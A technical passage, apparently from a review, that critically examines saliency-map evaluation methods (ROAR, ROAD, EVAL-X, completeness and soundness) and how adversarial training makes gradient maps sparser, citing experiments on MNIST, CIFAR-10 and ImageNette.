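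They analyse this with mutual information. I(A; B) is the average amount by which learning B reduces the uncertainty about A, and a condition after a vertical bar means that this third quantity is already known. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the image after filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is all the class information available to the new classifier, which limits how accurate it can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the surviving pixel values, which is what a tester wants to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask would still add for someone who had already seen the filled image.

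In the left-or-right example, the object is equally likely to be on either side, so the class carries 1 bit of information. Removing the pixels highlighted by a perfect map removes the whole object and leaves only the plain background, so the values of the remaining pixels contain no information about the class.

| | Painted patch | Invisible filling |
|---|---|---|
| Class information in the surviving pixel values | 0 | 0 |
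| Class information in the mask | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Part of it that the filled image hides | 0 | 1 bit |
| Available to the new classifier (first + second − third) | 1 bit | 0 |

With a painted patch, the perfect map gets the worst possible score.

Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without any pixel values. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, which averages over noisy copies of the image, the network classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A second, small network trained to spot which pixels had been replaced by a fixed colour made almost no mistakes, so a classifier retrained on the altered images could detect the mask and use its shape to help predict the class.

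The same leak seems to affect Hooker and colleagues' results. For guided backpropagation on Birdsnap, accuracy was 55.5% with half of the pixels removed and 59.8% with 90% removed. The pixels left after the larger removal are a subset of those left after the smaller one, so their values can't contain more evidence. A likely explanation is that the larger hole's outline reveals more about the class. Guided backpropagation partly redraws the image, so its masks may well look like birds.

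On MNIST, the leak could decide the result entirely. A map that marks every non-black pixel can be made without a classifier. If the tester replaces the marked pixels with the dataset's mean, every image becomes an even grey digit on black, which a new classifier should read easily, so the map would get close to the worst possible score. If the tester replaces them with black, every image is blank and no classifier can do better than guess, so the same map would get the best possible score.

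### Filling the hole from its neighbours

Rong and colleagues' repair is to fill the hole so that its outline is hard to see. They assume that each removed pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

This assumption is reasonable for photographs. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between pixels is 0.89 for direct neighbours and 0.82 for diagonal ones. Each removed pixel gives one such equation. When two removed pixels are neighbours, each appears in the other's equation, so a program has to solve all the equations together. It then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages.

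Suppose a black area (0) meets a white area (1) at a vertical edge, and the tester removes two pixels in the same row, a on the black side and b on the white side. Their equations are

a = b/6 + 1/6

b = a/6 + 2/3

The solution is a = 0.29 and b = 0.71. The filling hides the hole quite well, but it also puts back some of the evidence, because a softer edge remains.

Rong and colleagues then compared eight methods on CIFAR-10: Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, each in its plain form and in the SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions. They ranked the methods with different versions of the test, and the table gives the rank correlation between those rankings.

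| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of its family under MoRF and the best under LeRF, but with the new filling it was the best under both.

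Since retraining now made little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues dropped it. They called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Scoring one method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR.

These are large improvements, but the leak can't account for all of them. Agreement between MoRF and LeRF rose almost as much without retraining, when the classifier has no chance to learn what an outline means. The filling probably also helps by making the images look more like the classifier's training images. Rong and colleagues write only that the leak might be responsible for a major share of the inconsistency.

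ROAR and ROAD could also agree because they share a bias, and there is good evidence that they do.

### A preference for connected regions

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the saliency maps, not the images, with two filters: a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel, and a filter that replaces each score with the highest score in the 3 by 3 square around it. They then ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (photographs of birds).

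Both filters improved the ROAR score for most methods and removal levels. The gains were largest for the birds, although Song and colleagues show the size of each gain only in charts. Only Grad-CAM had mixed results, probably because its maps are so coarse that a slight blur hardly changes them. Both filters also improved most of the ROAD scores.

A filter that receives only the map can't add information about the classifier, so Song and colleagues conclude that ROAR can rate a map higher for containing less information about the classifier. This is correct, but it is weaker evidence against ROAR than it sounds, because discarding information can improve the map's ranking of pixels. Gradient maps are noisy, and averaging neighbouring scores may cancel some of the noise and bring the ranking closer to what the classifier relies on.

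Their comparison of two random maps avoids this objection, since neither map depends on the classifier. One removes scattered pixels and the other removes a single rectangle of the same area. On the bird photographs, with 30% of the pixels removed, accuracy was 72.7% when they were scattered and 43.8% when they formed a rectangle. With 70% removed, accuracy was 67.7% and 17.1%, respectively.

Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so removing scattered pixels hides less than removing the same number in a block. If 10% of a CIFAR-10 image, or 102 pixels, is removed in a scattered pattern, most of each pixel's neighbours remain and show roughly what was there, whereas a square of roughly 10 by 10 pixels can hide a frog's whole head. ROAD's filling doesn't solve this, because it restores scattered pixels well but can't reliably restore the middle of a large hole.

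This casts some doubt on Hooker and colleagues' main result. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which seemed to remove whole objects, left accuracies of 10 to 28% on Birdsnap at 70% removal. Removing a random rectangle left 17.1% on a different bird dataset, which is in the same range. The comparison is rough because the datasets and training differ, but Hooker and colleagues' random control removed only scattered pixels, and a random rectangle would have been much harder to beat.

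Song and colleagues also compared the unfiltered maps of different methods. On CIFAR-10, a map's total variation accounted for 82 to 85% of the differences in ROAR accuracy, depending on how many pixels they removed, so one could predict most of the ranking from the smoothness of each method's maps alone.

Earlier CIFAR-10 studies fit this pattern. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used CIFAR-10 for ROAR because testing 8 methods at 5 levels with 3 runs each takes 120 rounds of training, too many for ImageNet. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps, was among the clear winners, and Integrated Gradients did poorly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduced InputIBA, which did slightly worse than two methods with smoother maps. After smoothing, InputIBA did about as well as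 they did.

ROAR uses only the ranking of the pixels, so soft edges alone don't raise a map's score. Blurring raises it by making the top-ranked pixels form connected regions. A finely detailed map is therefore at a disadvantage to a soft one, regardless of which is more faithful. Song and colleagues don't want to discourage the use of ROAR, but they recommend reporting total variation along with the score. A stricter control would be to give each image the saliency map of a different image. That map would be just as smooth as the image's own, so smoothness couldn't explain any difference between their scores.

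### One kept pixel per digit

A leak through the mask does more harm when a network learns to produce the masks, because training can reinforce the leak. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies two such methods, L2X and INVASE. Both jointly train a selector network, which takes the whole image and selects the pixels to keep, and a predictor network, which predicts the class from only those pixels. Training rewards the pair for correct predictions from few pixels.

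Dabkowski and Gal's mask network and NICE, when it explains MNIST, face a fixed classifier that can't adapt to the masks. A predictor that learns alongside the selector can. Suppose the selector has become good at recognising digits, and the pair settles on this code:

| Digit in the image | Pixel that the selector keeps | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First in the top row | 0 |
| 1 | Second in the top row | 1 |
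| 2 | Third in the top row | 2 |
| … | … | … |
| 9 | Tenth in the top row | 9 |

The top row of an MNIST image is normally black whatever the digit, so the value of the kept pixel carries no information about the class. The predictor gets the class from the pixel's position alone, and it is right whenever the selector has identified the class correctly. Training can't improve on this, because the predictions are accurate and the explanation is a single pixel.

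The code works only if the predictor can distinguish a kept black pixel from a removed one. L2X multiplies the image by the mask, so if black has the value 0, both pixels become 0 and the selector would have to choose white pixels instead. It would still have many positions available.

Jethani and colleagues prove that this is the general outcome of perfect training. If the image determines the class, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and every kept pixel adds to the penalty, the best solution keeps at most one pixel per image. Where the class is uncertain, the selector can use other masks to signal its confidence. There are 306,936 masks that keep just two of 784 pixels.

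A related fault is that an explanation can omit a feature that determines which other features matter. Suppose the class depends on pixel B when pixel A is white and on pixel C when A is black. The selector can use A to choose whether to keep only B or only C. The predictor can then infer A's color from that choice, so A never appears in the explanation although every prediction depends on it. In three artificial datasets with such a feature, L2X selected it for only 24 to 62% of the examples.

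Retraining can't detect the code, because a new classifier trained on the masked images can learn it too. Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, trains a classifier on images in which every pixel has an even chance of being kept, regardless of the image. These masks contain no class information, so there is no code to learn. The tester then runs this classifier on the images masked by the selector. Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, also trains its predictor only on randomly masked images, and the selector has to find pixels whose values help that predictor.

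The next table shows the results on MNIST. BASE-X is a version of REAL-X that trains its two networks together, as L2X and INVASE do.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel kept | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A network given the whole image reached 97.8% accuracy. L2X came within two points of that with one pixel per digit, but EVAL-X's accuracy on those pixels was about chance. BASE-X selected only a few pixels or none for some 1s and 7s. INVASE seems to have had a different problem, because it selected much the same pixels for every digit.

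L2X's maps put the entire score on one pixel, so they have the highest possible Gini index. A reader who considered only concision and the predictor's accuracy would choose the method with the least informative maps.

EVAL-X is trained with random masks that keep about 392 of the 784 pixels, give or take a few dozen, so its training images practically never have only one pixel left. It may therefore fail on L2X's masks partly because they are unfamiliar, which is the problem retraining was meant to solve. The verdict on L2X still holds, because one pixel can't identify a digit. The gap between 50% and 87% is harder to interpret, since the methods may also keep different numbers of pixels. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each subset of features and found similar results, but nobody could train a model for every subset of 784 pixels.

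Two radiologists ranked the four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X's average rank was 1.08. This evidence of plausibility agrees with the EVAL-X results on MNIST but can't replace them.

### Completeness and soundness

A fixed classifier can't learn to read the class from a mask's shape, but the shape can still mislead it. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) made masks for CIFAR-10 images by searching for pixels that raise the probability of a chosen class, including wrong classes. The classifier gave one photograph of a bird a probability of at most 0.00001 for "frog". With a mask made for "frog", that probability averaged about 0.71, while the probability of "bird" averaged 0.90 with the mask made for "bird". If masks can support both answers, the success of the "bird" mask is poor evidence that its pixels caused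 the prediction.

Gupta and colleagues borrow two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove false ones. They treat a saliency map for a class as a proof that the classifier sees this class in the image. Let f be the class's probability for the whole image. Let g be its average probability when the classifier sees only the top-ranked pixels on a grey background, averaged over different numbers of kept pixels. Then

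completeness = g/f, but at most 1

soundness = f/g, but at most 1

Completeness is low if the marked pixels give a class a much lower probability than the whole image does, and soundness is low if they give it a much higher one. To prevent tiny probabilities from dominating the scores, Gupta and colleagues set a small minimum for g in the first formula and for f in the second. The worst-case scores are the lowest value over all classes for each image, averaged over the images.

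One of their ImageNet examples has a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". They compare masks made with a weak and a strong penalty on total variation.

| | g for "desk" | g for "desktop computer" | Worst completeness | Worst soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Strong penalty | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The weak penalty gives a mask that more than doubles the probability of "desktop computer". Anyone who checks only the predicted class would miss this and think the weak penalty is better.

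A linear classifier shows why smoothness can help. Suppose five pixels in a row contribute +3, −1, +3, −1 and +2 to the score, and a positive total means class A. The total is 6, so the classifier picks class A. A mask that may keep any pixels can keep just the two negative ones, for a total of −2, and so appear to justify class B. If the mask has to keep three pixels in a row, the possible totals are 5, 1 and 4, which all support class A. Gupta and colleagues prove a general version for pixels in random order, provided the row is long enough. Unlike most arguments for coherent masks, this one doesn't depend on how the masks look to people.

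Their supplement gives the worst-case scores for CIFAR-10.

| Weight of the total variation penalty | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case completeness | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Worst-case soundness | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

In this experiment, f was at least 0.1 and g can't exceed 1, so soundness can't fall below 0.10. The masks without a penalty are at this minimum, which means that for nearly every image, the search found a mask that made the classifier almost certain of some wrong class. With the strongest penalty, soundness rose to 0.19. If all images were alike, the most convincing wrong class would then have a probability of 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53.

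In the table above, the penalty lowered completeness on CIFAR-10 by 0.19 and raised soundness by only 0.09. This hardly supports Gupta and colleagues' description of it as greatly improving soundness with a small loss of completeness. A milder test in the same supplement supports them better. It considers only the two most probable classes and averages over all numbers of kept pixels, whereas the table covers 20 to 60% of the image. In that test, the strongest penalty raised soundness from 0.17 to 0.57 and lowered completeness from 0.92 to 0.77. Smoother masks make it harder to argue for the runner-up, but when the search can choose among all the wrong classes, it usually still succeeds with one of them.

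A method can also easily score well on soundness without explaining anything. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, random maps had a worst-case soundness of 0.69, not far below the best score of 0.84. A method that returns the same mask for every class also does well, because it never produces a mask to support a wrong class. Gupta and colleagues call this cheating and found that it considerably raised their own method's soundness without lowering its completeness. They therefore also check how complete the masks are for the less probable classes, where a single shared mask does badly. NICE's mask network receives only the image, so it would have the same unearned advantage in soundness.

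## Adversarially trained classifiers and their sparser gradient maps

The methods so far aim for a better map of a given classifier, but training the classifier differently can also produce a concise map. Classifiers trained to withstand small, malicious changes to their input have clearly sparser gradient maps than ordinary ones, although nobody designed this training to improve explanations.

### Training on the worst small change

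An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing every pixel so slightly that a person sees no difference. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that this is mainly because neural networks behave almost linearly. In a linear classifier, an attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε can lower the class score by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

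by moving each pixel against the sign of its weight. If the 784 pixels of an MNIST image all have weights of 0.05 or −0.05 and ε is 0.1, the score drops by 3.9, although no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of the brightness range.

Adversarial training prepares the network for such attacks. It looks for the parameters that minimise

average over the training images of [ largest loss that an attacker can cause by changing each pixel by at most ε ]

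This is called a min-max problem, because training minimises a quantity that the attacker maximises. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so the training program approximates it. A common method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, returns any pixel that has moved further than ε to that limit, and repeats. The program then updates the network's parameters on the altered image as it would on an ordinary training image.

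Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on altered images also lowered a network's error on ordinary MNIST digits. Later studies with stronger attacks mostly found that this training reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

### Why the gradients thin out

Near any one image the loss is almost linear, so for a small ε the worst loss is roughly

ordinary loss + ε × sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels

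Adversarial training therefore acts much like ordinary training with a penalty on large derivatives. The penalty is the sum of the derivatives' sizes, so derivatives of 3 and 4 for two pixels give a penalty of 7, while derivatives of 5 and 0 give only 5. Training therefore favours the second pair. If the attacker's limit were instead on the square root of the summed squared changes, the penalty would be the square root of the summed squared derivatives, which is 5 for both pairs.

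The penalty alone doesn't guarantee a sparser map. Halving every derivative halves the penalty but leaves the Gini index unchanged. The map becomes sparser only if the derivatives of some pixels shrink more than those of others.

Chalasani and colleagues show why this happens in a one-layer network, where each pixel has a single weight. Suppose the pixel values are shifted so that a pixel averages +a for one class and −a for the other. The pixel's strength, a, measures how closely the pixel is associated with the class. The table compares a strong and a weak pixel, each with a small positive weight.

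| | Strong pixel | Weak pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Average value for the first class | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Average value after an attack with ε = 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Effect of ordinary training on the weight | Grows | Grows |
| Effect of adversarial training on the weight | Grows | Shrinks |

After the attack, the strong pixel still points to the right class on average, but the weak one points to the wrong class, so the network does better by ignoring the weak pixel. For small weights, the average update in one training step is proportional to a − ε, where a is the pixel's strength. The update is negative when a is below ε, and training pushes the weights of weaker pixels more strongly towards zero.

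The theorem describes a single training step, not the finished network. It can also describe the weighted average of a group of pixels, but it assumes that the group is independent of all other pixels once the class is known. This assumption fits photographs poorly, since their pixels depend on each other across the whole image.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to two-layer networks. In the limit of infinitely many training images and hidden units, with ε shrinking to zero at a suitable rate, training selects a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among such classifiers, it selects one that minimises the average sum of absolute derivatives plus a measure of the network's complexity.

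So in this idealised setting, when several classifiers do equally well on the task, adversarial training picks one with small and probably sparse gradients, without losing accuracy. Real training uses a fixed ε and a limited number of images, so it may still reduce accuracy. The proof is also for a closely related method that is equivalent to adversarial training only for certain loss functions, although Lunk and colleagues found that the two gave very similar results on CIFAR-10.

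### Integrated Gradients

Much of the evidence on sparsity uses Integrated Gradients as well as the gradient map. For an image x, a baseline image u (usually black) and a classifier output F, the score of pixel i is

IG_i = (x_i − u_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i along the straight path from u to x

The path matters when the output levels off. Suppose an output depends on one pixel, rises at a rate of 2 until the pixel reaches 0.5, and then stays at 1. If the pixel is white (value 1), its derivative is 0, so its score in the gradient map is 0. Along the path from black to white, the derivative is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 1, so Integrated Gradients gives the pixel a score of 1, which equals the change in the output from the baseline to the image. With several pixels, the scores add up to that change.

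Chalasani and colleagues show that, for a one-layer network, each pixel's score is proportional to (x_i − u_i) × w_i. A pixel with a weight of zero therefore scores zero, so sparse weights give sparse maps.

They also prove that, for a one-layer network and the usual loss functions, training for stable explanations is equivalent to adversarial training. Training for stability adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for how strongly a small change to the image could alter that loss, measured by summing the absolute Integrated Gradients scores between the original and changed images. The ordinary loss plus this penalty exactly equals the adversarial loss.

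### Gains on the two datasets and Fashion-MNIST

Chalasani and colleagues then tested whether the effect occurs in deep networks. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes in the same format as MNIST. For comparison, they trained networks without attacks but with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, a standard way to make weights sparse. The table shows how much the average Gini index of the Integrated Gradients maps rose and how much accuracy fell, both relative to an ordinary network.

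| | Adversarial training: rise in Gini | Accuracy lost | Weight penalty: rise in Gini | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ε = 0.3) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (ε = 0.1) | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (ε = 1/255) | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |

Results with DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, were similar on MNIST (0.06) and slightly better on Fashion-MNIST (0.08).

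The gain on MNIST looks small partly because the Gini index has little room to rise. A digit's black pixels always score zero, so the saliency map for a digit with 150 white pixels has a Gini index of at least 0.81 for any network.

The weight penalty nearly matched adversarial training for one-layer models on two non-image datasets, as the theory predicts. It achieved little in the deep networks, where the derivatives depend on weights in many layers. The sparser maps of adversarially trained deep networks therefore don't seem to come from sparser weights, and the one-layer proof is at best a partial explanation.

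These experiments measured concision and accuracy but not faithfulness. The maps could have become sparser because the adversarially trained networks use fewer pixels, or because the maps leave out more of the pixels the networks use.

One result on MNIST makes the first possibility more likely. The 2024 paper *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* looks for sets of pixels that provably fix a network's prediction as long as the other pixels change only slightly, and it found that adversarially trained networks tend to need smaller sets. However, adversarial training is meant to make predictions harder to change, so one would expect fewer pixels to be enough, whatever the network's saliency map looks like.

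### Three ways of training, compared

Bhusal and colleagues repeated the comparison with a test of faithfulness. For each of three datasets, they trained one classifier ordinarily, one adversarially, and one adversarially with a smoothing step inside the network. The third dataset, ImageNette, has ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet. They computed maps for 1,000 test images per dataset, chosen at random from those all three classifiers got right. The table shows their results for the gradient map.

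| | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini index | ROAD score | Output-side instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 0.22 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 0.21 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 0.23 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 0.23 | 2.55 |
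| CIFAR-10, with smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 0.13 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 0.13 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette, with smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 2.77 |

The ROAD score is the average drop in output during the deletion test, so higher is better.

On the two small datasets, adversarial training made the gradient map much more concise but barely changed the faithfulness score. The score rose from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10 and fell from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST.

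In Bhusal and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised the share of misclassified CIFAR-10 images from 9.1% to 19.5%. Chalasani and colleagues had lost only about half a percent of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their ε was 1/255. Bhusal and colleagues used 0.1, which is about 25 times as large if both refer to the same brightness scale. On ImageNette, accuracy fell by 25 points while the Gini index rose by 0.02.

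The choice of saliency method affected faithfulness more than the training did. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Integrated Gradients had a ROAD score of 0.42, twice that of the gradient map, and a Gini index of 0.61. Switching to Integrated Gradients would therefore have given a more concise and apparently more faithful map without changing the classifier or reducing its accuracy. Adversarial training further raised the ROAD score for Integrated Gradients to 0.49 and the Gini index to 0.71.

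The ROAD scores are also hard to compare across classifiers. Samek and colleagues found that deletion scores change as a network trains. If removing random pixels lowered the ordinary classifier's output by 0.10 on average and the adversarially trained one's by 0.13, the difference between the classifiers would account for the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.23. Scores for random pixels would show whether this happened, but Bhusal and colleagues don't give any. ROAD also favours maps whose top pixels form connected regions, which may have helped the smoothed network on ImageNette.

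### Maps that change when the output hardly does

The last column of the table measures what Bhusal and colleagues call output-side stability. They look at small changes to an image that don't alter the predicted class, and take the largest value of

relative change in the map / change in the class scores

A high value means the map can change a lot while the classifier's output stays almost the same. Adversarial training made this measure worse on all three datasets, by 19% on Fashion-MNIST and 9% on CIFAR-10. The paper describes this as an important trade-off, because when two images and their outputs are nearly identical, users expect the explanations to be nearly identical too.

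Two features of the measure could produce this result even if the maps were steadier. One is that it divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores. Suppose the same small change to an image alters an ordinary network's map by 40% and its class scores by 2, and alters an adversarially trained network's map by 30% and its class scores by 1. The ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.3, although the second map is more stable. Adversarial training is meant to keep the output steady, so it should make the denominator smaller.

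The other is that the formula divides the change in each pixel's score by that pixel's original score. A pixel whose score goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one whose score goes from 0.5 to 1. A sparse map has many scores close to zero, so tiny changes in those scores can make the map look unstable.

A second measure, structural similarity, involves neither division and supports this suspicion. Bhusal and colleagues used it to compare the maps before and after adding random noise to the images, and found that adversarial training made the maps more stable.

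Their remedy for the output-side problem is to smooth the network's internal feature maps, the grids of numbers that each layer passes to the next. After the first block of layers, they insert

output = A + mix(blur(A))

where A is the set of feature maps, "blur" replaces each value by a weighted average over a 3 by 3 window, and "mix" is a learned combination of the blurred maps. The idea is that fine, rapid fluctuations inside the network make its gradient fluctuate too. Adding A back preserves the detail that the classifier needs.

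On Fashion-MNIST, smoothing undid about two thirds of the damage to the gradient map's output-side stability. On CIFAR-10, it improved the figure only from 2.55 to 2.54. Moving the block deeper into the CIFAR-10 network, after the third group of layers, gave a figure of about 2.57, slightly worse than without smoothing.

The comparison of blurs is also open to doubt. Bhusal and colleagues tried a Gaussian blur, which gives the centre of the window the most weight, and a plain average. Their printed formula sets the Gaussian's width from the image size. For a Fashion-MNIST image, this gives a standard deviation of 4.55 pixels, so the corners of a 3 by 3 window get 95% of the centre's weight, and the two blurs are almost the same.

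Yet the instability of the Integrated Gradients maps on this dataset was 8.56 with the Gaussian, 10.18 with the average and 9.19 without blur. If the formula is right, much of the difference between 8.56 and 10.18 must be chance variation between training runs. The apparent benefit of the Gaussian, a drop from 9.19 to 8.56, is smaller than that difference. The formula may be a misprint, but repeated training runs would have been a better basis for either conclusion.

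### Ratings from 65 students

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each image came with a map from each of the three classifiers, in random order and without the classifiers' names. The students rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

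| Mean rating | Ordinary | Adversarial | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is sufficient to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Based on it, I trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Of the students asked to pick the most comprehensible of the three maps, 58% chose the smoothed network's, 27% the adversarially trained network's and 15% the ordinary one's. Students often called the ordinary maps "too noisy". Some described the adversarially trained network's maps as "sharper but incomplete" and complained that the maps missed structure around the object. Another comment was that the smoothed maps matched the object better.

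These are judgements of plausibility, because a student can see whether a map matches a shoe but not whether the classifier uses the parts the map marks. It is fair to criticise a map as incomplete only if the classifier relies on the missing parts. If the classifier recognises the shoe by its heel alone, a faithful map should mark only the heel.

The trust ratings are more worrying. The students' trust rose by one point on a five-point scale when the maps came from adversarially trained classifiers, which make twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. The students saw only the maps, so they couldn't have known about these mistakes, or about the classifiers' resistance to attacks, which might justify more trust.

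The jump from about 2 to about 3 is large enough to take seriously, but the further rise in trust from 3.08 to 3.14 is too small, even though the paper reports it as highly significant. Some of the paper's p-values are as low as 10⁻⁴⁰. With one result per student, the test it used can't produce a p-value below about 10⁻¹⁹, so the analysis must have treated every rating as independent, although each student gave many.

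### Predicting what the classifier will do

The students only rated the maps. Nobody tested whether they could predict what the classifiers would do with a new image, which someone who understands a classifier should be able to do at least some of the time.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran such a test with 64 participants and an ordinary network that recognises objects in photographs. For each of 14 new photographs, participants predicted whether the network would detect a particular object, which was a cat in half of the cases and a horse in the other half. They could study 12 similar photographs with the network's answers. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, made by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer.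 All participants earned an extra 50 pence for each correct prediction.

Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.045), and the maps did not affect how confident people felt.

Even the better figure is poor. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, correctly in 6 and wrongly in 4, so a participant who always answered "yes" would have been right 71% of the time. Participants didn't know these proportions, but the comparison shows how little they learned about the network from the maps.

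Across both groups, they predicted 79.4% of the network's correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses, where an explanation would have been most useful. They generally expected the network to be right far more often than it was.

The maps did change what people paid attention to. With maps, 83.9% of the features that participants thought the network was sensitive to were ones a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or outlines, compared with 54.6% without maps. Participants paid less attention to general properties such as lighting and contrast, which may also affect the network's output. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a saliency map can't show such properties, because they don't belong to particular pixels. A map can therefore draw attention away from a real cause of an error.

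They used a network with ordinary training and photographs much larger than CIFAR-10's, so their result doesn't show that sparser maps would fail in the same way. Bhusal and colleagues could have tested this by giving their students the same task with the three classifiers.

### A clearer map of a different classifier

The noisy map and the sharp map of the same frog explain different classifiers, so the sharp one is not necessarily the better explanation. Both may be accurate if the classifier behind the noisy map relies on many weak cues and the other relies on few.

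In the one-layer proof, ordinary training lets the weights of weak pixels grow, while adversarial training shrinks them. A faithful map of an ordinarily trained network should therefore be spread over many pixels, and making it sparse would hide part of what the network does.

The results of adversarial training thus don't show whether anyone can explain the original classifier better. Bhusal and colleagues' first two CIFAR-10 classifiers differ by ten points in accuracy, so they must disagree on at least a tenth of the test images. Nobody can learn why the first classifier labeled an image a bird from a map of the second.

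The sparser maps benefit anyone who can still choose which classifier to use. A network that relies on fewer pixels is easier to explain both concisely and faithfully, and it also resists attacks. However, adversarial training lowers accuracy, and the loss will be too large for some uses.

### Sparse afterwards or sparse from training

The alternative to adversarial training is to leave the classifier unchanged and make its gradient map sparse afterwards. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) compare the two approaches on one photograph in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*. They measure fidelity by dividing a map's MoRF deletion score by the plain gradient map's score.

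| | Gini index | Fidelity to the gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, ordinary network | 0.42 | 100% |
| The same map, made sparse afterwards | 0.72 | 17% |
| Gradient map, adversarially trained network | 0.70 | 100% |

They conclude that training achieves the same concision without the loss of fidelity. The figure in the last row can't support this, because it compares the new network's gradient map with itself and would be 100% for any network. It shows that the method of making the map hasn't changed, not that the map is faithful to either network.

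The loss in the second row is also avoidable, since cubing the scores makes a map sparser without changing its deletion score. But the example shows that some ways of cleaning up a map greatly change the ranking.

Gong and colleagues provide better evidence from ImageNette, where they trained networks against attacks of increasing strength. They measured faithfulness with DiffROAR, which retrains classifiers after removing the top-ranked or bottom-ranked pixels and compares their accuracy. A higher score means the top-ranked pixels carry more of the evidence for the class.

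| | Accuracy | Gini index | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 0.47 | 1.81 |
| ε = 0.01 | 90.5% | 0.57 | 2.95 |
| ε = 0.05 | 84.1% | 0.62 | 2.12 |
| ε = 0.10 | 78.9% | 0.66 | 1.97 |

Training against the weakest attack improved concision, accuracy and DiffROAR. With stronger attacks, concision continued to rise while accuracy and DiffROAR fell, so the most concise maps did not have the best faithfulness score. Like ROAR, DiffROAR doesn't directly measure what the original network used. Checking this directly requires specially made data such as BlockMNIST, in which part of each image carries no information about the class.

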